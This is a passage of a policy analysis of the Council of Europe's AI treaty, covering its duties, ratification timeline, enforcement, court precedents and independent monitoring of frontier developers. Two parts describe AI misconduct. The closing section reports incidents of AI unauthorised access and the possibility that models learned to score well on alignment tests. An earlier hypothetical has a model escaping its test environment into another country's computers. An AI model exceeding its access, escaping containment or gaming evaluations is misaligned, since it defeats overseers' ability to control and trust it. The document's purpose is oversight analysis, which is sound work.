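Some changes from the drafts strengthened the treaty. The drafts mentioned testing only before first use, and the final text adds testing after significant modifications. The drafts also required monitoring of harm "resulting from the use" of AI. The final Article 16 requires monitoring for risks as well, so an authority could look for warning signs before anyone is hurt.

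### The duties against a frontier safety standard

The table compares the treaty with the six elements of a frontier safety standard. An element is present if a Party would breach the treaty by not having it, and absent if no binding article requires it. It is partial if a binding article covers some of it or leaves the decision to the Party.

| Element | Result | What the treaty contains |
|---|---|---|
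| Definition of the models covered | Absent | One definition for all AI systems; a Party may create its own category for frontier models |
| Risk assessment by the developer | Partial | Article 16 requires measures to assess risk, but the state may do the assessing, and the article names neither loss of control nor weapons |
| Testing before release and internal use | Partial | Testing before first use "where appropriate", with internal use unclear |
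| Incident reporting to an authority | Absent | Monitoring and documentation, but no duty to notify anyone of an incident and no threshold |
| Independent checking | Partial | Article 8 requires adequate oversight; access for outside auditors is only a suggestion in the explanatory report |
| Power to stop a release | Absent | A duty to consider bans on certain uses |

These results assume that a Party applies Chapters II to VI to private companies. If it chooses "other appropriate measures" instead, even the partial elements may not apply to a frontier developer.

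The lack of an incident reporting requirement is perhaps the most surprising gap, because the treaty already requires most of the groundwork. A state must have measures to monitor AI systems and document their risks and impacts. It must also ensure that authorised bodies receive relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights. But a developer could keep complete records of a serious incident without having to report it, unless national law required it to. The treaty also lacks a power to stop a release, which is harder to fix because Article 16(4) covers the use of AI systems but not their release.

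### Rules for uses and rules for capabilities

Much of the treaty shares this focus on uses. Article 5 concerns how people use AI to affect democratic institutions, Article 8 refers to specific contexts, and Article 16(2) refers to "context and intended use". A frontier model's dangerous capabilities, however, are largely fixed in training, before anyone has chosen a use.

A company might describe its new model as an assistant for office work, study and programming. An assessment based on these uses might find that the model gives biased advice on hiring or reveals personal data, but the assessors would have no obvious reason to check whether it can help someone modify a virus. If a hospital, a school and a bank then adopt the model, each would assess its own use. None of them is likely to test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, and few such organisations would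 have the expertise. The most serious risk would then go unexamined even though everyone had carried out a proper assessment.

There are still good reasons to regulate uses. The same model can help a student revise or help an official decide asylum claims, and only the asylum office knows whose rights are at stake. It is also hard to separate good capabilities from bad ones, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker may need much of the same knowledge. Rules on uses let the researcher continue working. But they depend on the user's cooperation, and someone planning an attack will not complete an impact assessment. For this kind of risk, the developer is often the last party in the supply chain that a regulator can expect to comply.

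The Convention's wording is arguably broad enough to include catastrophic harm. Article 16(1) covers risks "posed by artificial intelligence systems" and requires states to consider "actual and potential impacts" on human rights. Killing people with a pathogen would affect the right to life, which Article 4 protects through states' existing obligations and which HUDERIA lists as potentially relevant. Article 16(2) requires states to take account of intended use but does not stop them from considering misuse, and HUDERIA's zero questions specifically mention misuse and deployment beyond a system's intended purpose. The Council of Europe's explanatory report adds that duration and reversibility are very important in judging risk, and that developers can address certain risks effectively only at the design stage.

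The reading that the treaty covers catastrophic risk is more convincing than the narrow one. A state that refused to consider mass deaths because no developer intended them would struggle to reconcile its position with the words "potential impacts". The preamble is the strongest evidence for the narrow reading. It distinguishes the specific challenges that the Convention addresses from "wider risks", including those to human health, and only encourages consideration of the wider risks. The removal of the article on health also supports the narrow reading. But a preamble cannot easily exclude the right to life from Article 4.

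The broad reading is much weaker on what a state must then do. The treaty adds no new human rights obligations, so it requires capability testing only if the right to life already does or if a state finds it appropriate under Article 16. Probability counts as well as severity, and a government may believe that a catastrophe is very unlikely. One Party could make developers test for dangerous capabilities and withhold any model that fails. Another could consider the same evidence, decide that its criminal law and product liability rules are sufficient, and allow the model to be sold. Both could plausibly report that they had complied with Article 16.

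## How states join and when the treaty takes effect

The duties in Articles 4 to 16 do not bind anyone yet. By early December 2026, 27 months after the Convention opened for signature, only the EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina had ratified it. Bosnia did so on 28 October, according to *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), a monthly list from the Council of Europe's Treaty Office. The November list has no entry for the Convention.

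### What is still missing

Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Bosnia's ratification counts towards both totals, but the EU's counts only towards the five because the EU is not a member state. The Convention therefore needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from member states. The third could come from a country outside Europe, such as Japan or Canada.

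There is no shortage of signatures. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories: 15 member states, five other states and the EU.

| Date of signature | Member states | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | EU, Israel, United States |
| November 2024 | Montenegro | |
| February 2025 | Liechtenstein | Canada, Japan |
| March 2025 | Switzerland | |
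| May 2025 | Ukraine | |
| September 2025 | | Uruguay |
| December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | |
| January 2026 | Armenia | |
| May 2026 | North Macedonia | |
| June 2026 | Albania | |

None of the 27 EU member states has signed the treaty. Of the Council of Europe's 19 members outside the EU, all except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have signed.

Some web pages wrongly report that the treaty is already in force. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and lists the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova among the states that had ratified. None of these four states had ratified the treaty, and France had not signed it.

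States can complete the procedure faster than this record suggests. The Council of Ministers of Bosnia and Herzegovina decided in June 2025 to join, according to its announcement after its 81st session. The country signed that December and ratified less than eleven months later.

Another Council of Europe convention, which sets up a commission to decide compensation claims for war damage in Ukraine, opened for signature in December 2025. Ireland, Ukraine, the EU, Latvia, Norway, the Netherlands and Moldova ratified it between May and October 2026. Norway, Ukraine and Moldova had signed the AI treaty before that convention existed. The delay in ratifying the AI treaty probably has more to do with priorities and uncertainty about what national law must contain than with the mechanics of ratifying.

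### Why EU member states do not ratify

The drafters allowed for EU member states to join. Article 27 requires "Parties which are members of the European Union" to apply EU law in their dealings with one another. But the EU's position is that it has exclusive competence to conclude the treaty, meaning that its member states cannot conclude it themselves.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) explains that, under the EU's founding treaties, the EU has exclusive competence over an international agreement if concluding it "may affect common rules or alter their scope". According to the EU's Court of Justice, this can be the case when EU law already largely covers the agreement's subject. The precedents the Commission cites include the court's opinion on the Marrakesh Treaty, which makes published works easier for blind people to obtain.

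The Commission then compares the Convention with the AI Act. Both cover public bodies and private companies, and in its view both leave out national security, military activities and research. The AI Act fully harmonises the rules on selling and using AI systems in the EU. Separate treaty duties for France or Poland in the same field could interfere with those common rules. The Commission concludes that the Convention should be an "EU only" agreement rather than a "mixed" one, which the EU and its member states would join side by side.

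This reasoning is persuasive for most of the treaty, but less so for national security. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, whereas a Party to the Convention may choose to cover such activities. National security is the sole responsibility of the member states, so the EU cannot make that choice for them, and they cannot make it under the treaty unless they become Parties. The Council of the European Union's draft *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025) avoids the problem by describing these activities as excluded from the Convention altogether. It would also require the Commission to take no position on them when the Parties meet.

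To ratify the treaty, the EU then needed a qualified majority of its governments and the consent of its parliament. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The governments adopted *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the European Union, 2026) on 21 April, and the EU ratified on 15 May at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău. No single EU government could have vetoed the decision, and national parliaments did not have to ratify the treaty.

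Under EU law, agreements that the EU concludes bind its member states. Once the Convention is in force, France, the home of Mistral AI, will have to respect it even though France is not a Party. One ratification therefore extends the treaty to 27 countries, which is a great advantage for anyone who wants common rules across a region. But it also means that 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 member states cannot help bring the treaty into force, so the three ratifications required from member states must all come from the other 19.

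The one exception is that, under the draft decision, the Commission should propose letting EU member states join alongside the EU if the EU does not get the 27 votes it wants in the Conference of the Parties. This is the meeting of all Parties that will follow up on the treaty. But the Parties will settle the voting rules only after the treaty enters into force, so member states joining this way cannot provide the ratifications still needed for that to happen. The draft also leaves open who would join any later AI treaty, because the EU would assess its competence again for each one.

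### Working out the dates

The table shows when the treaty would take effect if all three missing ratifications arrived by 15 December 2026, which is a very optimistic assumption.

| Step | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Last missing ratification | At least two of the three from member states | 15 December 2026 |
| End of the waiting period | Three months | 15 March 2027 |
| Entry into force | First day of the following month | 1 April 2027 |
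| Rules of procedure for the Conference of the Parties | Within 12 months of entry into force | By 1 April 2028 |
| First national reports | Within two years of becoming a Party | By 1 April 2029 |

If the last ratification came on 1 January 2027 instead of 31 December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 May 2027 rather than 1 April. Each further month of delay postpones the later dates by a month too.

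If a state ratifies after the treaty takes effect, its dates depend on when it ratifies. If Norway ratified on 15 June 2027, for example, the treaty would bind it from 1 October 2027, and its first report would be due by 1 October 2029. The other Parties might already have reported by then.

Even on the optimistic assumption, the first reports could arrive more than four and a half years after the Convention opened for signature. Developers would have replaced their frontier models several times by then. A government such as Norway's could pass a law on frontier models before the Convention binds it, but no other government can demand such a law under the Convention until it is in force.

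Until the treaty takes effect, states that have signed or ratified it have one duty under general treaty law, which is not to defeat its object and purpose. A signatory can end this duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. The duty is easy to meet, and a government would probably not breach it just by failing to regulate a frontier developer.

### Who can join later

The 46 member states, the EU and the eleven other states that took part in the negotiations can sign and ratify at any time without anyone's permission. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru negotiated the text but have not signed, so they can still join this way.

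Every other country has to accede under Article 31. This group includes China, India, Brazil and South Korea. Accession cannot begin until the Convention is in force, and then goes through several steps:

1. The Committee of Ministers consults the Parties and obtains the consent of every one of them.
2. The Committee votes on an invitation. This takes the same majority as adopting a treaty, and every Party with a seat on the Committee must also vote in favour.
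3. The invited country deposits its instrument of accession, and the treaty binds it after the usual wait of three to four months.

Any Party can therefore keep a new country out. Bosnia and the EU would both have this power from the first day. The EU has no seat on the Committee of Ministers, but its consent is required because it would be a Party. The United Kingdom could vote on an invitation without ratifying, but it would have to ratify to block one alone, which gives governments that care who joins a reason to ratify early.

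If China wanted to join so that it could take part in common rules for frontier models, some Parties might welcome it because it has so many frontier developers. Others might share the American negotiators' worry that China would join without accepting limits on its security services, and a single Party's refusal would keep China out. The unanimity rule protects the treaty's character as a human rights instrument, but it makes the treaty poorly suited to bringing rival AI powers together.

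### One reservation and a quick exit

States often attach reservations to a treaty to exclude or change particular duties for themselves. Article 34 of the Convention allows only one reservation, for federal states. It lets a country such as the United States, Canada or Switzerland accept the treaty's obligations consistent with the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states. The central government remains bound. If a matter falls to the constituent states and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the central government must inform them of the treaty's provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act.

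This could matter for frontier AI because several of the leading developers are based in California, which has its own law on frontier models. If the United States ratified with this reservation and a duty fell within California's powers, the federal government would have to recommend that California act, but would not have to ensure that it did. Congress could still regulate frontier developers nationwide, since training and selling models is interstate commerce. The reservation would therefore not excuse the federal government if it had the power to act and chose not to.

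The treaty bans other reservations, so a government cannot, for instance, ratify it and exclude Article 16. But a government that wants lighter duties for its companies hardly needs a reservation, because it can choose them in its declaration on private actors.

States can also specify the territory to which the treaty applies, and can extend it to further territories at any time. Ukraine declared that the treaty will not apply to territory under Russian occupation until Ukraine has regained full control of its borders and restored constitutional order there.

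Under Article 35, a Party may denounce the treaty at any time without giving a reason, and its duties end after the same wait of three to four months. The European Convention on Human Rights is much harder to leave, because a state must have been a party for five years and then give six months' notice.

Such a short notice period would be a weakness in a treaty on frontier models. A government that saw a chance to attract a developer, or feared that a rival was getting ahead, could drop its commitments in less time than some developers need to train and test a new model. The other Parties would have a few months' warning but could not stop it from leaving. But an easy exit also makes governments less nervous about joining, especially when nobody knows what AI will look like in five years. The treaty would survive some departures, because under general treaty law a treaty stays in force even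 if it has fewer parties than it needed to take effect.

### How far the main signatories have got

Seven of the signatories matter more than the rest for frontier AI, because of their developers, their research or the size of their markets.

The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind's head office, so it would be the most valuable of the member states that could still ratify. The government has to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can block ratification. British governments also normally put any necessary domestic law in place first. The UK has no general AI law, although the Convention does not strictly require one.

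**Switzerland.** The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify the Convention and adapt Swiss law to it. It signed the treaty the following month. The government asked its officials to prepare a draft for public consultation by the end of 2026. Parliament must then approve the treaty, and voters may be able to demand a referendum. Switzerland is unlikely to be among the first five to ratify.

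Norway has promised to apply the treaty most fully to companies, so it needs the most legislation. It belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends much EU market law to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. In June 2025 its government published a draft law to apply the EU's AI Act in Norway. The draft law would supply many of the rules promised in Norway's declaration, so it would be natural for Norway to finish it before ratifying the treaty.

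**Ukraine.** Ukraine's parliament has to pass a law to ratify the treaty. The declaration Ukraine made on signing commits it to little new legislation on companies, which should make ratification easier. Ukraine also wants to join the EU, so it will have to adopt the AI Act anyway.

**Japan and Canada** both signed on 11 February 2025, the last day of the AI Action Summit in Paris. In May 2025 Japan passed an AI law that relies on cooperation from companies and contains no penalties. Japan could present this law as one of its "other appropriate measures". Canada is further from having such a law. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

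**United States.** The Biden administration signed the Convention in September 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he took office in January 2025, which removed much of the domestic policy the American negotiators had relied on. On the day Japan and Canada signed the Convention, the United States refused to endorse the Paris summit's declaration on AI. It has not withdrawn its signature from the Convention, but under the usual procedure for treaties, two thirds of the Senate would have to support ratification.

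The first Parties are therefore likely to be the EU and a group of small states. Albania, Andorra, San Marino, Bosnia and the EU could together bring the treaty into force. That would start the reporting deadlines and open accession to the rest of the world, but only the EU among these Parties has a significant AI industry to regulate.

### The Budapest Convention as a precedent

The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which CAHAI cited as a precedent, requires its Parties to criminalize certain computer-related acts and to help one another investigate them. It has the same rule on entry into force as the AI treaty and a very similar rule on accession, so its history is the best available guide to how far and how fast the AI treaty could spread.

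The Budapest Convention opened for signature on 23 November 2001, and 30 states signed that day. Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania were the first five to ratify it, the fifth ratification came in March 2004, and the convention entered into force that July. It had four ratifications 27 months after opening for signature, and the AI treaty has two after the same time.

The difference is partly due to the EU's exclusive competence. Most of the smaller and newer democracies that brought the Budapest Convention into force have since joined the EU. Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania were not yet members when they ratified it, but they are now, so they could not ratify the AI treaty today.

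Larger countries took much longer to ratify the Budapest Convention. All seven signatories discussed above also signed that treaty on its first day. Norway, Ukraine and the United States ratified it in 2006, the United Kingdom and Switzerland in 2011, Japan in 2012 and Canada in 2015. If they took as long over the AI treaty, the first of them would ratify in 2029 and Canada in the late 2030s. They could move faster, since AI is a much more urgent political subject than cybercrime was in 2001. Still, a country's signature is a poor guide to when it will ratify. South Africa signed the Budapest Convention in 2001 and had not ratified it 20 years later.

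The Budapest Convention spread further beyond Europe. By the end of 2021 it had more Parties than the Council of Europe has members, and countries are still joining. The Council of Europe recorded Papua New Guinea's accession in May 2026, and Seychelles followed in September and Kazakhstan in October. Each accession needed the consent of all existing Parties, so the unanimity rule does not have to keep a treaty small. Kazakhstan's accession also shows that the Parties admit countries that are not established democracies. Parties to the AI treaty might be stricter, because it has human rights and democracy in its title.

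Countries had a practical reason to join the Budapest Convention. Police investigating fraud often need data from a server abroad, and the treaty gives them a legal basis to request it and a contact available day and night. These benefits grow as more countries join, and the treaty is especially useful because the United States, where many large internet companies are based, is a Party. The AI treaty offers much less. Its Parties should exchange relevant information about AI risks "as appropriate", but joining gives a country no right to see a developer's test results or to have a dangerous model withheld from its market.

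The American ratification of the Budapest Convention would also be hard to repeat with the AI treaty. President George W. Bush told the Senate in 2003 that the United States would need no new legislation to carry out the Budapest Convention, because American law already met its requirements. The United States has no comparable federal law on AI, and the current administration does not want the AI treaty to become a reason for one. Russia and China never joined the Budapest Convention, despite its practical advantages. The AI treaty could similarly gain dozens of Parties without including the United States or China, which build nearly all frontier models.

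## How compliance is monitored and enforced

Once the Convention is in force, its Parties will mostly monitor one another. Chapter VII provides for meetings, national reports, exchanges of information and oversight bodies in each country. The Convention has no committee of independent experts, inspections, complaints procedure for individuals or penalties. A government that neglected Article 16 would face criticism from other governments and perhaps from its own oversight body. The European Court of Human Rights could go further, but it applies a different treaty and usually acts only after someone has suffered harm.

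### The Conference of the Parties

Under Article 23, the Parties' representatives consult in a Conference of the Parties about how the treaty is working, new technology, possible amendments and the effects of any declaration. If Ukraine became a Party, for instance, the Conference could ask it what its "other appropriate measures" for companies were. The Conference can also recommend how to interpret or apply the treaty. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, these recommendations are not binding, but the Parties should take them into account in good faith.

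The treaty sets no timetable for meetings. Under the adopted text, the Secretary General convenes the Conference "whenever necessary", and must do so if the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the Parties asks. The explanatory report allows a meeting only on request, but the treaty text should prevail. The Secretary General could therefore call the Parties together after a serious AI incident without waiting for a request.

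The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. A single Party could therefore delay the rules by maintaining an objection, and the treaty has no fallback if the deadline passes. The rules will govern how the Conference follows up on the treaty, including how it handles national reports. If the EU and a few small states are the first Parties, the United Kingdom or Japan would later join a system that others had designed.

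The Conference may also hold public hearings. It would need outside experts for frontier models, since few diplomats could judge a developer's test results, but it can only propose to the Committee of Ministers ways to bring them in. The Council of Europe's ordinary budget covers the member states' share of the costs. Other Parties, including the EU, each agree a contribution with the Committee, and the treaty sets no minimum.

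Article 23's closest equivalent to a sanction is a power to restrict the participation of a Party that the Council of Europe has expelled for seriously violating its basic principles. Similar measures can be taken against a non-member Party if the organisation has cut relations with it on comparable grounds. Neither power covers a Party that has only broken the AI treaty.

### What governments must report and share

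Article 24 requires each Party to report within two years of joining, and "periodically" after that, on what it has done about AI in public bodies and private companies. Even a government that relies on voluntary measures must describe them. But each government writes its own report, and the treaty does not require anyone to check or publish it. A government could truthfully report that it had issued safety guidance to developers without mentioning that none of them followed it.

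The Conference could improve on this because it decides the format of the reports. It could ask every Party to list the frontier models trained on its territory, the tests that developers ran before release and any serious incidents. A government that omitted this information would at least have to explain why. The explanatory report also encourages the Parties to invite signatories that have not ratified to share what they are doing, so the United States could take part without ratifying the treaty.

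Article 25 requires the Parties to exchange, "as appropriate", relevant information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The duty also covers risks that arise in research and in the private sector, so it is one of the few parts of the treaty that could apply to a model still inside a laboratory. If Norway and Switzerland were both Parties, and a Norwegian authority learned that a model had broken out of its test environment and entered computers in Switzerland, Norway would find it hard to argue that telling the Swiss was inappropriate.

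But Norway's government would have to know about the incident first, and the treaty does not require a developer to report one. Article 25 sets no deadline. A government that knew could say the information was commercially sensitive, or that the matter concerned national security and fell outside the treaty.

### Oversight bodies in each country

Article 26 contains the firmest duty in the chapter. Each Party must have at least one independent and impartial body to oversee compliance, and must ensure that it has the powers, expertise and resources it needs. The Party can create a new body or designate an existing authority, such as a data protection regulator.

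Article 26's requirement of expertise could be demanding for a country with a frontier developer. An equality body with a few lawyers could investigate a biased recruitment tool, but it could not tell whether a model would help someone attack a power grid. If none of the country's oversight bodies could examine a frontier model, the other Parties could reasonably say that it had not met Article 26. A country that only uses these models could justify having much less oversight capacity.

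The treaty is less strict about the oversight body's independence. Under the explanatory report, the body needs "a sufficient degree of distance" from the government and the legislature, but the oversight function can sit inside a government body that assesses or supervises AI. A ministry that wanted to attract AI companies could therefore host the office that checks them. The body also oversees the treaty's obligations "as given effect by the Parties", so if a government has chosen a voluntary code for private developers, the body may have little more than that code to check them against.

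The Parliamentary Assembly's rapporteur, Ævarsdóttir, proposed spelling out these bodies' powers, including powers to investigate and to act on complaints. She also wanted national parliaments to take part in following up on the treaty. The final text includes neither proposal, although Article 14 requires that people be able to complain to a competent authority. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer at the talks, objected that the draft lacked sufficiently robust and independent oversight at both the international and national levels.

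The quality of oversight will therefore vary with national law. In the EU, the AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine them. A Party without comparable legislation could end up with an overseer that can only ask developers to cooperate.

### Disputes between Parties

If Switzerland believed that another Party had let a company release a dangerous model without testing it, Article 29 would require the two governments to seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. If both agreed, they could take the matter to the Conference, which could only advise them. The treaty sets no procedure for settling disputes, and neither government could use it to take the other to court or arbitration without the other's consent.

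Only Parties can use Article 29, so a person harmed by the model would have to persuade a government to take up the case. Governments seldom bring human rights disputes against friendly states. General treaty law allows Parties to suspend a treaty in response to a serious breach, but Switzerland would be unlikely to make its people safer by dropping its own AI safeguards.

### Stronger monitors in the same organisation

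The Council of Europe has stronger monitoring for its anti-torture treaty than for its AI treaty. The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture visits prisons, police stations, psychiatric hospitals and other places where public authorities hold people. Its members are independent experts, normally one for each state that has joined the anti-torture treaty. The committee tells a government that it intends to visit the country, but its delegation can arrive at individual sites unannounced, see the files and speak to detainees in private. Its reports are confidential unless the government agrees to publication. If a government refuses to cooperate or to improve matters, the committee can issue a public statement by a two-thirds majority.

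In September 1996 a delegation from the committee searched the anti-terror department of Istanbul's police headquarters and found a device adapted for giving electric shocks and equipment for hanging people by the arms. The committee published the findings in December. The following March, Turkey shortened the time that police could hold suspects in security cases, although the European Court of Human Rights was also pressing it to change. A monitor that relied on the government's own reports would not have found the equipment.

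Under **GRECO**, the Group of States against Corruption, a government answers a questionnaire and is visited by a team of officials and experts from other countries. All the members then adopt a report with specific recommendations. The government has about 18 months to act before GRECO grades its response to each one. If the results are poor, GRECO keeps asking for reports and can write to ministers or send a high-level mission. In 2011 it criticised Switzerland for having no federal rules on political party funding. The Swiss government resisted for years, but parliament passed a transparency law in 2021, partly in response to a popular initiative on the subject.

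GRECO is especially interesting for AI because the United States has been a member since 2000, although it has never ratified the Council of Europe's criminal law convention on corruption. An American government has therefore accepted visits and public criticism from European peers, at least on a subject where it thought its own laws were good.

GREVIO monitors the Istanbul Convention on violence against women. Its 15 members, who act as independent experts, study the government's report, gather evidence from women's organisations, visit the country and publish their findings. A separate committee of governments can then turn the findings into recommendations. GREVIO can also open a special inquiry if it receives reliable reports of serious or persistent violence. In its 2017 report on Denmark, GREVIO urged the government to define rape by the absence of consent, and Denmark did so in December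 2020. Danish campaigners had been asking for the same change, so GREVIO was not solely responsible for it.

None of these bodies can impose a fine, but each can find out what happens in a country and keep raising the subject until the government responds. The AI treaty gives the Conference no such means of its own. Copying the anti-torture committee would also be difficult, because its inspectors enter places that the state runs or controls, whereas a frontier laboratory is a private company with valuable secrets. Each Party would have to pass a law requiring developers to let inspectors in.

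### What the European Court of Human Rights could add

The European Court of Human Rights applies the European Convention on Human Rights, not the AI treaty, but it can use other Council of Europe treaties as evidence of what European states expect of one another. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* it referred to two environmental conventions, neither of which was in force. The AI treaty could influence the Court in the same way, even in a case against a member state that had not ratified it.

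That case began with a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in 1993. Waste buried nearby slum houses and 39 people died, nine of them relatives of the applicant, Maşallah Öneryıldız. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. When the Grand Chamber (the Court's highest formation) ruled against Turkey in 2004, its reasoning ran roughly as follows:

1. The right to life obliges a state to take appropriate steps to protect people within its jurisdiction. This applies to any activity that may endanger life, "whether public or not", and above all to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature.
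2. The state must have rules that fit the particular risk. They should cover licensing, operation, security and supervision, and should make those responsible take practical precautions. The public must also have access to information about the danger.
3. The Turkish authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk. They could have installed a system to extract the gas, which would not have been an excessive burden.
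4. After the deaths, the courts had to hold people properly to account. They had given two mayors suspended fines worth less than ten euros each, which was a separate violation.

Public authorities ran the tip, but the Court has applied the same principles to private conduct. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), it found that Italy had failed to protect people near Naples from the illegal dumping and burning of waste over many years. The applicants did not have to prove that the pollution had caused a particular illness.

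In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), the Court addressed climate change, a global problem with many contributors. An association of more than 2,000 older women, together with four individual women, argued that Switzerland's climate policy left them exposed to dangerous heatwaves. The Grand Chamber ruled for the association under the right to respect for private and family life, which also covers serious environmental harm. It found important gaps in Swiss law, including no carbon budget or similar limit on the country's remaining emissions. It gave states considerable freedom to choose their methods but much less in deciding whether to set adequate targets.

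The Court could hold Switzerland responsible if reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. It did not ask whether the harm would have happened anyway, and Switzerland could not excuse itself by pointing out that other countries emit far more.

### Would the Court's reasoning carry over to frontier AI?

The basic duty should apply to frontier AI fairly easily. Developing a model that can help people make biological weapons looks like an activity that may endanger life. The developers' own risk reports would help show what a government knew or ought to have known. Under the reasoning in *Öneryıldız*, a member state with such a developer would need rules suited to the danger, whatever it had declared under Article 3 of the AI treaty.

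Victim status would be harder to establish before a disaster than after one. The family of someone killed in an AI-assisted attack could bring a case, but a person who fears a future catastrophe probably could not. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court rejected the complaints of the four individual women because they had not shown a high enough exposure to harm and a pressing need for protection. It let the association's complaint proceed because of special features of climate change, including the burden on future generations. In *Cannavacciuolo*, it declined to extend this rule to associations concerned with pollution. A group campaigning on AI safety could argue that AI is more like climate change than local pollution, but the Court would have to go further than it has so far to accept that argument.

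Proving **causation** would require evidence that the applicants might not have. A government could argue that the attacker would have found the same instructions in a textbook or a foreign model. But under the Court's test, the applicants would need to show only that a measure such as compulsory testing had a real prospect of preventing or reducing the harm. They would still need to know what the model had told the attacker, and the developer would hold those records. In the climate case, the judges could also rely on decades of scientific assessments that governments had approved, and nothing as settled exists for AI.

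Foreign developers are mostly beyond the Court's reach. Applicants can sue only states that are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the United States and American companies cannot be defendants. A Swiss resident harmed by an American model could complain that Switzerland failed to control the model's use there, but not that California failed to control its training. Someone in Portugal would also find it hard to sue the United Kingdom over a model trained in London, because the Court has rejected a similar kind of cross-border claim. On the day of the *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment, it dismissed claims by young people in Portugal against 32 other states because the applicants were outside those states' jurisdiction.

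A complaint against an EU member state is more difficult still, because the EU is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights and the Court presumes that a state protects rights adequately when it merely carries out EU law. If France left a general-purpose model on sale because only the EU could restrict it, the applicants might have to show that the protection under EU law was manifestly deficient.

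These cases are also slow. Öneryıldız waited more than eleven years after the explosion for the final judgment. The Swiss women first petitioned their government in 2016 and won in 2024. The Court can order interim measures when someone faces an imminent risk of irreparable harm, but it mostly does so to stop deportations and extraditions. After a judgment, the Committee of Ministers supervises how the state carries it out. One good judgment could clarify for all 46 member states what the right to life requires of them before the next model is released, but someone would probably have to suffer serious harm first.

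### What a monitor would need inside a frontier developer

A monitor in Strasbourg or a national capital would first need access to more than published documents. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had such access to Anthropic's evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those with aims their developer did not intend) was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They did not think its safeguards or training would have been enough. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

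A government official who had read only the published report would have overestimated one of Anthropic's main safeguards, and could then have repeated the mistake in a national report under Article 24. Jurkovic and colleagues also had limited access, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions.

The public and private versions of the same report also differed on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public the speed-up was not yet twofold, while the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used the private version and other internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).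 It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Access also has to include models that are not on the market. As of the date the August report covered, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally. Under the AI treaty, a developer could argue that such a model was still exempt as research, and a national overseer would then need authority under another law to examine it.

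The monitor also needs people and time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews on one assessment, which covered a single subject at a single company. A government could manage this amount of work, but a small state's data protection office could hardly do it alongside its other duties. The treaty's provisions on cooperation would allow several countries to share a team.

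Outside scrutiny can also turn up facts that the developer has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while collecting material for METR, the company came across test records that its July search had missed. They contained a fourth case of unauthorised access, from January, beyond the three it had already disclosed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

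Even a well-staffed monitor lacks an agreed way to measure the risk. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for telling whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but training may have taught their models to do well on those tests. Companies also do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. A government could receive both the report and the review and have no official standard for choosing between them.

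A common format would let governments compare developers instead of reading each company's account on its own terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a first attempt. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. The Conference of the Parties could build on this kind of exercise when it designs the national reports.

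Publishing the evidence is harder. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, and a detailed public account could also help someone misuse a model. But without the evidence, readers have to trust the evaluators' judgement, and Cotra doubts that safety standards can develop on that basis.

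The anti-torture committee's procedure suggests a compromise. A monitor could give governments a full confidential report, publish a summary, and keep the right to make a public statement if the developer or its government refused to act. The governments would still have to trust one another with the confidential report. That might be easy among Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but much harder in a treaty that any country may eventually join.

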